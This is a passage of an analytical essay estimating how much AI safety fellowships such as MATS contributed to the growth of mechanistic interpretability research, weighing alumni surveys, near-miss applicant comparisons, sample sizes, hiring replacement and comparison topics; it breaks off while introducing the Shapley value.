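The 13% who would have had a mentor were eight people, so nearly all 63 fellows must have answered. They also answered before the program could influence their view of it. Both are advantages over the later alumni survey, which fewer than half of graduates completed.

MATS's report is inconsistent about whether fellows could choose more than one answer. Its summary says they could, but the instruction it quotes was to pick one category. If each fellow picked one, 37% said they would have done alignment research that winter without MATS. If they could pick several, some fellows may be counted in both research categories, and the figure could be as low as 24%.

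Both figures cover only one winter, so neither measures the chance that a fellow would have entered the field anyway. A fellow who would have taken classes might have started research a year later, in which case MATS sped up her entry but did not add a researcher. Another, who would have worked alone, might have run out of money by spring and left the field.

Asked what they would have done without MATS, one fellow said they would probably have taken a research engineering job at an AI lab, but added that this "may not have been realistic". Another named the Astra Fellowship, a similar program in Berkeley, or PhD research if Astra didn't exist either. The counterfactual share concerns a world without any training programs. Asking only about MATS is too narrow for this estimate because it makes fellows who would have joined another program look as if they didn't need one.

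### Papers, speed and pay

MATS reports that for 78% of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This is presumably 78% of those who had published alignment research (68% of the 72 respondents, or about 49), which makes it about 38 people. It can't be 78% of all respondents, because that would be 56 people, more than had published.

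Combining "possibly" with "probably" also hides how confident they were. If most of the 38 chose "possibly", the result is weak even as a set of opinions. The result also concerns publications rather than careers. The most common type was a post on the forum LessWrong, and someone who would never have written a particular post might still have become a researcher.

Another 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These figures come closer to measuring acceleration, since a first paper is one way to date a person's entry into the field, but MATS doesn't say whether these were first papers. Respondents could also tick several boxes, and at least one ticked contradictory ones. This person said that two conferences they had organized probably wouldn't have happened in any form without MATS, but also that MATS had sped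 them up by less than six months and by more than six months.

MATS also found that 30% of respondents would have taken part without a stipend. This is indirect evidence that some would have entered anyway, because people who would do research unpaid are unusually motivated. However, a person with no other way into the field might also accept no pay. In an earlier MATS survey, some alumni said they would have accepted so little because they had savings, a job to return to, or the free housing and food. MATS points out that alumni answer knowing how valuable the program turned out to be, and that the survey can't include anyone who stayed away because the stipend was too low.

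A few respondents to the 2024 survey described effects on their whole career. One said that without MATS they likely wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. This person would count toward the counterfactual share if their research were in interpretability. Another said that the program had "slowed down my interest and involvement" in AI safety. Programs can therefore also drive people away from the field, and a survey of people who still feel attached to a program will miss many of those it put off.

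When the 2025 alumni survey asked how MATS had helped, respondents most often chose research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, even though skills were the most common answer. The distinction matters because a stronger resume can help one candidate get a job over another without adding a researcher to the field. MATS warns that these answers are subjective and not a controlled estimate.

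### What 17 programs have published

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's talent programs in 2026. They include MATS, ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs, AI Safety Camp, Anthropic's fellowship and several programs that train people for policy work. She used AI tools to find what each had published about its results, then checked every figure against the original page.

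| What the program has published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |

The 17 overlap slightly, because Thomas-Walters lists both SPAR and Kairos, which runs SPAR. This doesn't change the zeros. The first zero matters most here, because every program that discusses its counterfactual effect relies on asking participants. MATS is one of the two that give a response rate.

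She argues that a high placement rate may largely reflect whom a program selects. If it admits people already determined to work in AI safety, many will later do so whether or not the program helped. She quotes Jamie Bernardi, who used to run an introductory course at BlueDot Impact, as writing in 2024 that people take such a course because the topic already interests them. AI Safety Camp also commissioned and published an outside assessment, which included a warning that some successful participants may not have needed the camp.

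The audit appears to misdate Christopher Clay's question about how many people would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. Thomas-Walters writes that Clay asked it in January 2024 and that nobody seems to have answered him since. But a comment on Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* mentions that MATS had 446 alumni, a figure that Ryan Kidd of MATS gave in January 2026. Two years earlier, MATS had admitted only about 220 people. Clay therefore probably published his post in the winter of 2025–26, and his question had been open for only months.

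The audit covers only what programs have published. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, published its own impact assessment in response. The assessment includes a response rate and caveats but no comparison group, which ML4Good says it will try to add for its next cohort.

### Using the admission cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity, the comparison of applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff. For a fellowship it takes four steps:

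1. **Score.** The program gives every applicant a score before deciding whom to admit, and keeps the scores of those it rejects.
2. **Cutoff.** It admits people who score above a certain number and rejects those below it. The method works best if nobody can adjust a score to push a particular person over the line.
3. **Outcome.** Eighteen months after the decision, a researcher looks up whether each applicant works full-time in the field, using the same sources for both groups.
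4. **Comparison.** The researcher plots the share working in the field against the score and fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones. The gap between the lines at the cutoff is the program's effect on people who score about that much.

In an invented example, 20% of all rejected applicants and 65% of all admitted applicants work in interpretability 18 months later. The 45-point difference overstates the program's effect because the admitted group was stronger to begin with. Among rejected applicants, the share rises with application score and reaches 40% just below the admission cutoff. It is 60% just above the cutoff, so the program's effect there is 20 percentage points.

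These two shares also give the quantity that the formula for the counterfactual share needs:

chance of entering anyway = share of near-miss applicants in the field ÷ share of admitted applicants in the field

Here it is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. Of every 60 graduates in the field, 40 would have been there without the program.

Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work in AI safety as the main outcome and publications as the second. For this estimate, the outcome would have to be interpretability research. The 18 months must also start at the same point for everyone, because results improve with time. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, 62% of the fellows who had finished about two years earlier had a publication, compared with 14% of those who finished about six months earlier. MATS attributes the difference largely to time, not to the quality of the fellows.

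*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), one of the studies she cites as a model, applied this method to research grants. It used all the review scores and funding decisions for recent PhDs who had applied to a large Dutch grant program, and compared applicants just above the funding threshold with those just below it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The study found no evidence that the winners owed this later success to work the first grant had paid for. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for further grants less often.

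That last result complicates any near-miss study of a fellowship. If rejection discourages people, the rejected group will do worse than if the program had never existed, and the comparison will overstate what the program adds.

### Was there a cutoff at MATS?

MATS has published enough about its summer 2026 admissions to judge whether the method would work there. MATS (2026) describes three stages. First, an AI system screened the applications. AI systems then scored the remaining applicants, and for empirical research they combined ratings of research skills, technical ability and soft skills into one number. Finally, applicants chose the research streams they wanted to join, and each stream ranked its own applicants.

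| Stage | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached the third stage | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |
| Went on the waitlist | 63 |

These numbers, from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, include plenty of rejected applicants, but the score didn't decide who got in. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 empirical-research applicants in the third stage into ten groups by score. The share who received an offer or a waitlist place was 19% in the lowest group, 30% in the third-lowest, 2% in the fourth-lowest, 28% in the fifth-lowest, and 38% in the highest. MATS interprets this as a "hard floor" below which applicants have almost no chance, but the rates in the lowest and third-lowest groups are not close to zero. Higher scores helped overall, but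 there was no score at which offers began.

Selection between the second and third stages was closer to a real cutoff, since the score decided most cases. But advancing didn't guarantee a place. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, no stream ranked any of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced by the regular route. If people just above a cutoff are no more likely to attend than people just below it, comparing the two groups can't measure the effect of attending.

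MATS's published figures leave the cutoff for advancing unclear. MATS puts it at 0.00, but 892 applicants who did not advance had an average score of 1.78. MATS also advanced some applicants for other reasons, such as an excellent coding test.

For interpretability the score mattered even less, because Neel Nanda selects his fellows through his own process. Of 23 people he had trained who were also in MATS's regular process, nine passed the second stage and 14 failed it. Streams ranked five of the nine who passed (56%) and eight of the 14 who failed (57%). These numbers are small, but they suggest that a study based on MATS's score would reveal little about one of the program's main sources of interpretability researchers.

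Earlier cohorts, which matter for growth from 2022 to 2025, are even harder to study. Until central review of applications began in summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants, so ratings from different mentors are not comparable. In winter 2023–24, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. A researcher would have to find each stream's last accepted and first rejected applicants and then combine the streams.

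### How many people the comparison needs

Without a usable cutoff, the practical alternative is to compare the people who received offers with those on the waitlist. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in each group working in the field. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the shares are 60% and 40%, n = 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95 people per group.

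A regression discontinuity needs more people because score and admission are correlated, which makes their effects harder to separate. The number rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r²), where r is that correlation. The factor is about 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve with the cutoff in the middle, and 4 if they are spread evenly around the cutoff. The study would then need roughly 260 to 380 people on each side, far more than the 189 people any stream ranked in summer 2026.

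The simple comparison is more realistic. The table shows the smallest difference it could detect with 80% probability at various group sizes, if about half of the people end up in the field and the researcher can trace everyone.

| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 95 and 95 | 20 points |
| Offers and waitlist, summer 2026 | 126 and 63 | 21 points |
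| The same, interpretability only | 33 and 16 | 42 points |
| Nanda's trainees, winter 2023–24 | 10 and 20 | 53 points |

The third row assumes that interpretability made up 26% of both groups, the share Kidd gave for an earlier round. At that share, MATS would need between four and five rounds to detect a 20-point difference in interpretability alone.

The last row compares the ten people Nanda admitted from his training course to the main program with the 20 he turned down. Because all 30 had trained in mechanistic interpretability, this comparison would show what the main program adds to the course, not the effect of MATS compared with no training. Nanda chose the ten partly on their work during the course, so they were probably stronger than the other 20.

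Even a successful study would leave a wide range of estimates. If the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waitlist entered the field at rates of 60% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 5 to 35 points. With the 60% held fixed, the chance of entering anyway could be anywhere from 42% to 92%. In the earlier example, with a participation share of 40% and a 50% chance of replacement, the counterfactual share would then be between about 2% and 12%. That is much better than no measurement, but a range this wide is a reason to pool several rounds or several programs. ARENA admits about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16, so each would need years of cohorts to run a useful study on its own.

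In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three cohorts. Such weak predictions suggest that luck plays a large part in who gets an offer among applicants near the line. However, the figures cover only admitted people, who differ less from one another than applicants do, and mentors often learn things from interviews and test tasks that aren't in the application. The people with offers were probably somewhat stronger on average, so a simple comparison with those who didn't get offers would somewhat overstate the program's effect.

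### Applicants who try again

Some rejected applicants enter a training program later, which makes them harder to use as a comparison group. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of the people who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Others who miss a place at MATS attend SPAR, ARENA or another program instead.

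Comparing attendees with near-miss applicants understates a program's effect if some of the near-misses later attend another program. Suppose that 60% of people who attend a program end up in the field, but only 30% would do so without one. If a third of the near-misses later attend MATS or an equally effective program, the share of near-misses in the field is 2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 60% = 40%. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 30 points to 20, and the apparent share of attendees in the field who would have entered anyway rises from 50% to 67%.

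Researchers can correct for this by recording which near-miss applicants later attended any program, then dividing the gap by the difference in attendance between the groups. Everyone in the admitted group attended a program, compared with a third of the others, so the difference is two-thirds, and 20 ÷ 2/3 recovers the 30 points. The same correction works when people turn down an offer. It assumes that the programs are about equally effective and that an offer or a rejection affects careers only by changing who attends. The second assumption would fail if the rejection itself discouraged applicants.

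Applying can also influence people who are rejected. Someone might hear of interpretability through an advertisement for MATS, study it for the application, be rejected and find a job in the field anyway. She might have done something else without the program, but in the comparison she counts as someone who entered without its help.

### Acceleration and the choice of fellows

Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason anyone gets hired. He added that MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a job at a leading safety organization, so the best applicants would presumably have taken such a job if they could. This is a fair argument that most fellows had no better offer at the time, but it doesn't show that they would still have had none a year later.

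Thomas-Walters answered that asking how soon people enter the field makes the study easier, because the date of someone's first job there is usually public. A single check at 18 months could miss the effect, so the researcher should compare the groups at several dates. A gap in how many people have entered that later closes means the program brought people in early, while a gap that lasts means it added people who would not otherwise have entered.

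The area between the two groups' curves also gives the time gained. Suppose the gap is 20 points after six months and again after a year, 10 points after 18 months, and zero after two years. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of a quarter of a year per admitted person. If 60% of both groups eventually enter the field, the gain is about five months per entrant, which is the *d* in the acceleration formula.

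Kidd's second objection was to random admission, which a commenter had suggested as a stronger test. He wrote that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the program can't make them work with people they don't want. He also thinks powerful AI may be only a few years away, so a cohort of slightly weaker fellows would be a significant loss, and results that take 6 to 18 months would come late. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her proposal avoids these problems because it uses decisions mentors have already made, and for past cohorts the wait for results is over.

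One commenter noted that a program running a retrospective study could analyze its data privately and publish the result only if it was favorable. To prevent this, the researcher should publish the definitions and method before seeing any data, and whoever looks up applicants' careers should not know who was admitted. Programs also collected these applications to choose participants, not for research. Thomas-Walters says programs would need either the applicants' consent or a documented legal justification, and should remove names from the data.

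### The few who matter most

Someone who works with ML4Good objected that comparing applicants at the cutoff examines the wrong people. In this person's experience, the top three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. No near-miss applicant resembles those three. MATS similarly says its application process is difficult because it expects most of its impact to come from its most promising applicants.

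Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to enter the field without the program. The program might therefore have the largest effect on whether applicants near the cutoff enter, even if they achieve less afterwards. Nobody has published data that would settle this.

If Thomas-Walters is right, applying the near-miss result to every graduate would overstate the programs' share of growth. But the objection matters less for an estimate of the field's size than for a funder, because a brilliant researcher and an average one each count as one person. The main exception is a graduate who founds an organization, because the people it hires are spillovers. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, for example, believes that something like his interpretability agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. Comparing individual careers would count Hoogland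 but miss any extra growth from the earlier start.

### Lotteries

Random admission would avoid most of the problems with scores. If chance alone decides who gets a place, admitted and rejected applicants are alike on average, and no cutoff is needed. The objection is that it seems unfair to turn away the best applicant because of a draw. Another commenter answered that the order among the best applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery announced in advance could be at least as fair as a ranking that looks more precise than it is.

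A partial lottery would meet much of the objection. In summer 2026, MATS could have made 100 of its 126 offers as usual, then filled the other 26 places by lottery from 89 people whom mentors were willing to accept. The strongest applicants would not risk losing a place to chance, and no mentor would get an unwanted fellow. One round could detect a difference of about 32 percentage points, and three rounds together could detect 20.

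How much a random draw would weaken the group of fellows depends on how well mentors can judge applicants near the line. If mentors can barely tell them apart, a draw would hardly weaken the group. If mentors can judge them well, Kidd's worry about weaker fellows is justified, but people on the waitlist really are weaker, and comparing them with fellows would overstate the program's effect. It is hard to reject both methods by arguing that selection is accurate for one purpose and noisy for the other.

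### Evaluations that nobody outside can read

Kidd also wrote that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS's impact. He suggested that these might be better than an independent study, because few evaluators have the expertise to judge the value of safety research. Critics responded that where a funder should give money is a different question from how many people a program added. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable, but doubted such a team would be easy to hire.

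His point about expertise is stronger for judging the quality of research than for measuring the size of the field. It is difficult to decide whether a paper reduces the risk from AI, but a careful reader can find out in a few minutes whether someone works on interpretability. The unpublished investigations may contain good evidence, and Coefficient Giving's continued support suggests that it found no reason in them to stop. Without their methods or numbers, though, we can't use them to estimate the chance that people would have entered the field anyway.

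MATS was working on a new impact analysis at the time of this debate. In late 2027, once 18 months have passed, looking up the 63 people on the summer 2026 waitlist and the 126 who received offers would take about 47 hours, at 15 minutes each.

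## Would universities and companies have grown the field anyway?

Even a perfect study of near-miss applicants could not show whether a graduate's employer would otherwise have given the job to another newcomer.

### From the person to the post

Suppose a company has money for five interpretability researchers and finds ten good candidates. If one of the five it hires had become a software engineer instead, the sixth candidate would have got the job, and the field would be the same size. If there had been only five good candidates, the post would have stayed empty, and the field would be one person smaller. The same would be true if the company had no fixed number of posts and hired everyone who was good enough.

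If the sixth candidate already works in interpretability, her move opens a place on another team. Filling that place may open another, and the field stays the same size only if someone from outside it fills the last one.

PhD places work much the same way, because a professor with funding for two students will usually take two. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a remark by Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that people about to start a PhD are most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A program graduate who takes a PhD place in a popular group has therefore probably displaced another keen applicant.

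Replacing one program graduate is much easier than replacing all of them. A hypothetical laboratory has ten posts and 40 qualified candidates, 34 from training programs and six from elsewhere. It hires eight program graduates and two others. If any one of the eight had never applied, another candidate would have taken the post, so each graduate looks replaceable. But if the programs had never existed, and none of the 34 had qualified another way, the laboratory would have had only six candidates. It could have filled four of the eight graduates' posts, and the other four would have stayed empty.

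The counterfactual share compares the real field with one that had no programs at all, so the chance of replacement in this example is 50%, not 100%. If the programs trained most of the applicants, a long queue for every job doesn't show that those jobs would have been filled without the programs.

### What employers could tell us

| Evidence | Replacement looks easy if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
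| Time to fill a post | Employers find someone within weeks | A slow search may only mean slow interviews |
| Quality of the runner-up | The employer would gladly have hired her | She may be a program graduate too |
| Hiring managers' answers | They remember several good candidates | People tend to overrate the person they chose |
| What happened after a declined offer | Someone else soon started in the post | There may be few cases |

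Declined offers are the most useful of these because the employer lost its first choice. A researcher could ask the main interpretability teams for a list of every offer they made between 2022 and 2025, then check whether someone held each declined post six months later. For each replacement, she would record any training program the person had attended and whether they already worked in interpretability.

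Nobody appears to have published such a record, or even the average time it takes to fill an interpretability post. Laura Thomas-Walters found nothing on replacement from any of the 17 programs she audited. The closest evidence she found came from career advisers at 80,000 Hours, who wrote that in 15 headhunting placements, the employer wasn't otherwise considering the candidate. This suggests that the employers would have missed those 15 people, though they might still have filled the posts with others.

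Managers at effective altruism organizations have discussed how much they would lose if their first-choice candidate turned them down, though none of the discussion concerns interpretability researchers. One participant calculated that some employers' answers, taken literally, made a first choice working 68% of full time as valuable as a second choice working full-time. The participant doubted these answers because the employers had probably seen their first choices at work and could only imagine the others. In *If you lose your top choice due to insufficient salary*, a commenter who mostly hires operations staff calls the final decision between several good candidates "pretty arbitrary". Another points out that employers can't test their own judgment because they never deliberately hire the second-best candidate.

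The gap between the best applicant and the runner-up depends partly on how ability is distributed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) compares a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a log-normal one. On a bell curve, the best of 100 applicants is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the runner-up 2.15. If ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, they score about 138 and 132, a difference of 4%. If ability is log-normal, its logarithm follows a bell curve, and a few people are far better than the rest. When that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the best applicant is typically e^0.36 = 1.43 times as good as the runner-up.

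Under the log-normal assumption, extra applicants keep improving the best hire even when there are already many, so programs could make interpretability teams noticeably better without making them larger. Using the formula would attribute this improvement to the programs, because a post counts as lost if the only substitute is clearly weaker, even though the runner-up would still fill it and the headcount would be the same. Anyone estimating the field's size should therefore treat a post as filled if the employer would have hired the runner-up, and should state this rule.

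### Few supervisors, many candidates

In late 2025, MATS Research, the charity that runs MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Even an organization with money can take on only a few juniors for each senior, so it hires people who need little supervision. Some large organizations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

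Both limits make replacement more likely. If a team can supervise only two juniors, it has no room for a third excellent graduate, but she could take the place of either one if they left. The interviews also contain evidence that replacement is not easy. A bad hire would take up so much of a supervisor's time that employers rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from someone they trust. Fellowships give employers months to observe people. Without that information, a cautious employer might leave a post empty rather than hire someone unknown.

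MATS Research describes its findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. It also chose which organizations to interview, and it has an interest in hearing that fellowships are useful for hiring. The interviews cover AI safety in general, not just interpretability.

Weronika Żurek reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after reading roughly three years of what organizations had published about AI safety hiring. She found strong programs for young technical researchers but a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor them. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research programs in 2026. McAleese counted about 600 full-time equivalents in all of technical AI safety a year earlier, so one year's graduates would outnumber the existing researchers by more than three to one. Some fellows attend several programs and others already have jobs, but employers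 would still have plenty of candidates.

Żurek had been in the field for four months and warns that her review leans on a few sources, especially MATS. Kairos, which runs SPAR, and Constellation, which runs the Astra Fellowship, also give a figure of 2,000 to 2,500, but this may be the same estimate. They add that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while an operations or management vacancy may attract zero to five. Their account is the closest thing to published evidence about runners-up for research posts, but it rests on experience and anecdotes and comes from an announcement of a new program for people who want to do something other than research.

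All of this describes late 2025 and 2026, after most of the growth had happened. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, so competition for places was much weaker at the start. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a May 2024 MATS report based on 31 interviews, found that the large AI companies wanted experienced experimenters to work through a backlog of experiments. These companies could probably have used additional researchers with enough experience.

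The chance of replacement was therefore probably lower for someone hired in 2023 than for a junior researcher hired in 2025. It was also lower for the few graduates who could soon supervise others, because each of them made room for more juniors. If an estimate uses a single value for all graduates, that value should be an average over these cases. The evidence doesn't justify a range much narrower than the 20% to 80% used in the introductory example.

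### What could have driven growth without programs

Language models gave people a reason to study interpretability even without training programs. A company that sells a model to hospitals or banks may have to explain the model's answers, and researchers could now experiment on systems that millions of people used. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that demand for explanations grows as models become more powerful and more widely used. They describe mechanistic interpretability as "sustained by that wave rather than being part of it", and say it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year at the five conferences by 2027.

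Universities could grow the field because they already had people who knew the subject. The interpretability track at the two large natural language processing conferences grew by 78% between 2020 and 2023, when MATS had barely begun. Established professors could start a project on a language model without a fellowship, and their PhD students joined the field as soon as they took up the topic.

Companies supplied many of the jobs, which training programs don't normally fund. Anthropic's safety staff grew from about 15 to 40 between McAleese's two counts. The seven interpretability organizations founded in 2023 and 2024 employed 65 full-time equivalents by 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Four of them (Goodfire, Transluce, Tilde and Guide Labs) have no known founder from MATS, and they employed 53 of the 65.

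A program can still help a company fill its posts. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and the university groups of David Bau and Max Tegmark among the employers of its alumni, but doesn't say how many of them each has hired. Program graduates could therefore hold many of the 53 posts, which would raise the participation share without showing that the posts depended on the programs.

Without training programs, funders would still have had the money they spent on them. Thomas-Walters puts the funding for AI safety talent programs at $70 million or more. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for 350 researcher-years. If 11% of the money went to interpretability, roughly the topic's share of McAleese's total for AI safety, it would support about ten researchers for four years. This estimate is rough because part of the money probably arrived after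 2025 and funders might have spent it on something else. But some of the programs' funders also pay for research directly, so some of the money might still have gone to research.

### Comparing interpretability with other topics

If language models alone caused the growth, the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability should have grown at roughly the same rate as the number on language models. Between 2023 and 2025, papers with a language-model keyword rose from 944 to 3,720, a factor of 3.9. Papers on mechanistic interpretability grew by a factor of 7.7, about twice as much. Something else may have contributed, or interest in explanations may have grown later than interest in the models.

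Anxiety about powerful models should also have increased interest in robustness, which concerns whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Khanbayov and Kurban found only modest and uneven growth in robustness research, so demand for trustworthy AI evidently didn't make every topic grow equally.

The better comparison is with topics that grew up at the same conferences but had few training programs of their own. No published study appears to make this comparison. Khanbayov and Kurban give growth rates for a few topics as examples of where their method for predicting fast growth failed. They divide each topic's highest yearly count in 2023–2025 by its count in 2022. The result is 4.4 for interpretability in general, which is a separate keyword from mechanistic interpretability.

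Had interpretability grown only as fast as a comparison topic, some of its growth would be missing:

share left over = (4.4 − growth of the comparison topic) ÷ (4.4 − 1)

| Comparison | Growth on 2022 | Share left over |
|---|---|---|
| Generative models | 4.8 | None |
| Causal inference | 2.5 | 56% |
| Federated learning (training on data that stays on many devices) | 2.5 | 56% |
| All papers at the five conferences | 2.27 | 63% |
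| Contrastive learning (training by comparing examples) | 2.1 | 68% |
| Offline reinforcement learning (learning from recorded decisions) | 1.6 | 82% |

The answer ranges from zero to 82%, depending entirely on the comparison topic. Generative models are closely tied to the recent boom, so they are a reasonable comparison if one thinks the boom explains interpretability's growth. Federated learning looks more like an ordinary specialty. Neither is clearly the right choice, and without explicit selection criteria, an analyst could choose the topic that gives the result they want.

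The remaining share of the growth also includes the effects of Anthropic's research and publicity, other companies' hiring, and academics starting to use a more fashionable keyword, so it can't all be credited to the training programs.

Fast growth without training programs is at least possible. Of the 223 topics with ten or more papers in 2022, 30 had tripled by their best year in 2023–2025. Some of the smallest topics grew faster than mechanistic interpretability. Between 2023 and 2025, papers on state space models, an alternative to the transformer, rose from 3 to 42, and papers on video generation rose from 4 to 84. Khanbayov and Kurban listed these topics because they had grown quickly, so the topics aren't typical, but they show that a sevenfold rise from a small base needs no special explanation.

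A reader of McAleese's 2025 analysis suggested, based on another chart, that the number of people working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful) was growing by 30–40% a year. McAleese's curve for technical AI safety rises by 21% a year. Over three years at these rates, capabilities research would grow to 2.2 to 2.7 times its size and technical safety to 1.8 times. Capabilities research relied mainly on universities and company hiring, so these ordinary routes can expand a field quickly when employers have enough money.

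The safety programs may still have helped, since safety research might have grown even more slowly without them. Interpretability also grew faster than either figure. The staff-based counts imply growth of 66% a year on the strict definition (25 to 114 full-time equivalents) and 52% on the generous one (83 to 289). Growth at the suggested capabilities rate from the same starting points would have produced between 34% and 70% of the actual increase.

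The remaining 30% to 66% reflects every difference between interpretability and capabilities research, including interpretability's small size in 2022. Both growth rates are also uncertain, because the 30–40% figure is one reader's inference and the 21% figure depends on McAleese's assumption of constant staffing.

### What program graduates built

The case that training programs added to the field's growth is stronger where graduates created jobs instead of filling existing ones. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that founders create jobs for other people by starting new organizations. MATS reports that about 10% of its earlier alumni have founded an AI safety organization.

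Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS" because the program let the future colleagues get to know one another's work. That reason is specific enough to take seriously. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus writes, "There's life pre-MATS and life post-MATS", and calls the program the turning point that prepared him for technical research.

Hoogland's history also shows that a program can add to interpretability by accident. His MATS project was about deceptive AI. While he was there, he became interested in how networks develop during training, then helped organize two conferences that led to the research agenda of Timaeus. Counting only the fellows with interpretability projects would leave him out.

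These are testimonials, mostly from MATS's home page, which features 13 people out of more than 500. A fellow who found the program useless is unlikely to appear there. Founders also can't observe what would have happened otherwise, although Hobbhahn and Hoogland know better than outsiders how they met their colleagues.

The direct effect on the size of interpretability is limited in any case. Timaeus, Decode Research and Simplex, the three interpretability organizations with a known MATS founder, had 12 full-time equivalents in 2025. If each has one full-time founder from MATS, at most nine of the 12 never attended a program. Assuming half of those nine would otherwise have worked outside interpretability, the spillover is 4.5 people, or 2% to 5% of the field's growth. Apollo had 19 full-time equivalents, but the number who worked on interpretability isn't public.

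Organizations can also have replacements. If Timaeus had never existed, its funders might have given the money to another interpretability group, which might have hired some of the same people. The spillover is smaller if some of the money and people would have gone to other interpretability groups anyway.

A software tool can reach more people than any one organization can employ. Joseph Bloom, a MATS fellow under Neel Nanda, wrote SAE Lens, a package for work with sparse autoencoders, and used to maintain TransformerLens, which lets researchers inspect and change the activity inside a language model. A student with either package can start experimenting without first spending months writing code. Bloom now heads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that works partly on interpretability. We don't know how many people entered the field because of his software, or how soon someone else would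 have written something similar.

The early history of sparse autoencoders shows why it is hard to credit such effects to a program. MATS presents a September 2023 paper on the method, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, as research by its fellows. But Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the later surge of work to results that Anthropic published that year. The fellows' paper may have added to the surge, but it would probably have begun without the fellows.

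Saphra and Wiegreffe also give the best independent reason to think that programs brought in new people. They are academics from the older community with no obvious interest in promoting MATS, yet they describe it as a key entry point for newcomers from outside machine learning. Such people are the least likely to get a PhD place or a company job without help. Robert Krzyzanowski, who went on to work on mechanistic interpretability, recalls that before MATS he had few relevant skills and little idea how to start. Bloom's degree was in computational biology and statistics.

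Saphra and Wiegreffe go further and credit the mechanistic community with the whole field's new popularity. That community includes the training programs, but also Chris Olah's original group and Anthropic, which were at work before MATS existed. Their judgment is therefore evidence that the community had a large effect, but it doesn't show how much of that effect came from training.

### Routes that feed each other

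The routes into the field depend on one another, so we can't estimate the training programs' contribution by subtracting the growth caused by companies and universities from the total.

Anthropic and MATS have supplied people to each other. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. She then joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored fellows at MATS and SPAR. Similarly, Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind and trains newcomers through MATS.

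MATS would have had fewer mentors, and its graduates fewer jobs to aim for, if the companies had never built interpretability teams. Without the programs, the companies would have known less about their applicants, but their senior researchers would have had more time for their own work or for interns. Universities are also tied to the programs, since some fellows are already PhD students and others start a doctorate afterwards.

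### Dividing joint credit

Suppose the field grew by 100 people and the only routes into it were programs and company hiring. The table shows the growth with each route available, for two invented fields. The routes depend on each other in one field and compete to fill the same posts in the other.

| Routes available | Growth if the routes depend on each other | Growth if the routes compete |
|---|---|---|
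| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Programs only | 20 | 80 |
| Company hiring only | 50 | 90 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

When training programs and company hiring depend on each other, removing the programs reduces growth by 50 people out of 100, and removing company hiring reduces it by 80. Both shares are correct, even though they add up to 130%. When the two routes compete, removing the programs reduces growth by 10 people and removing company hiring reduces it by 20, so the shares add up to only 30%. Most of the growth then seems to have no cause, because either route could have produced it alone.

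The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total so that the shares add up to exactly 100%. It imagines adding the routes one at a time, notes how much each adds when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. With two routes there are two orders:

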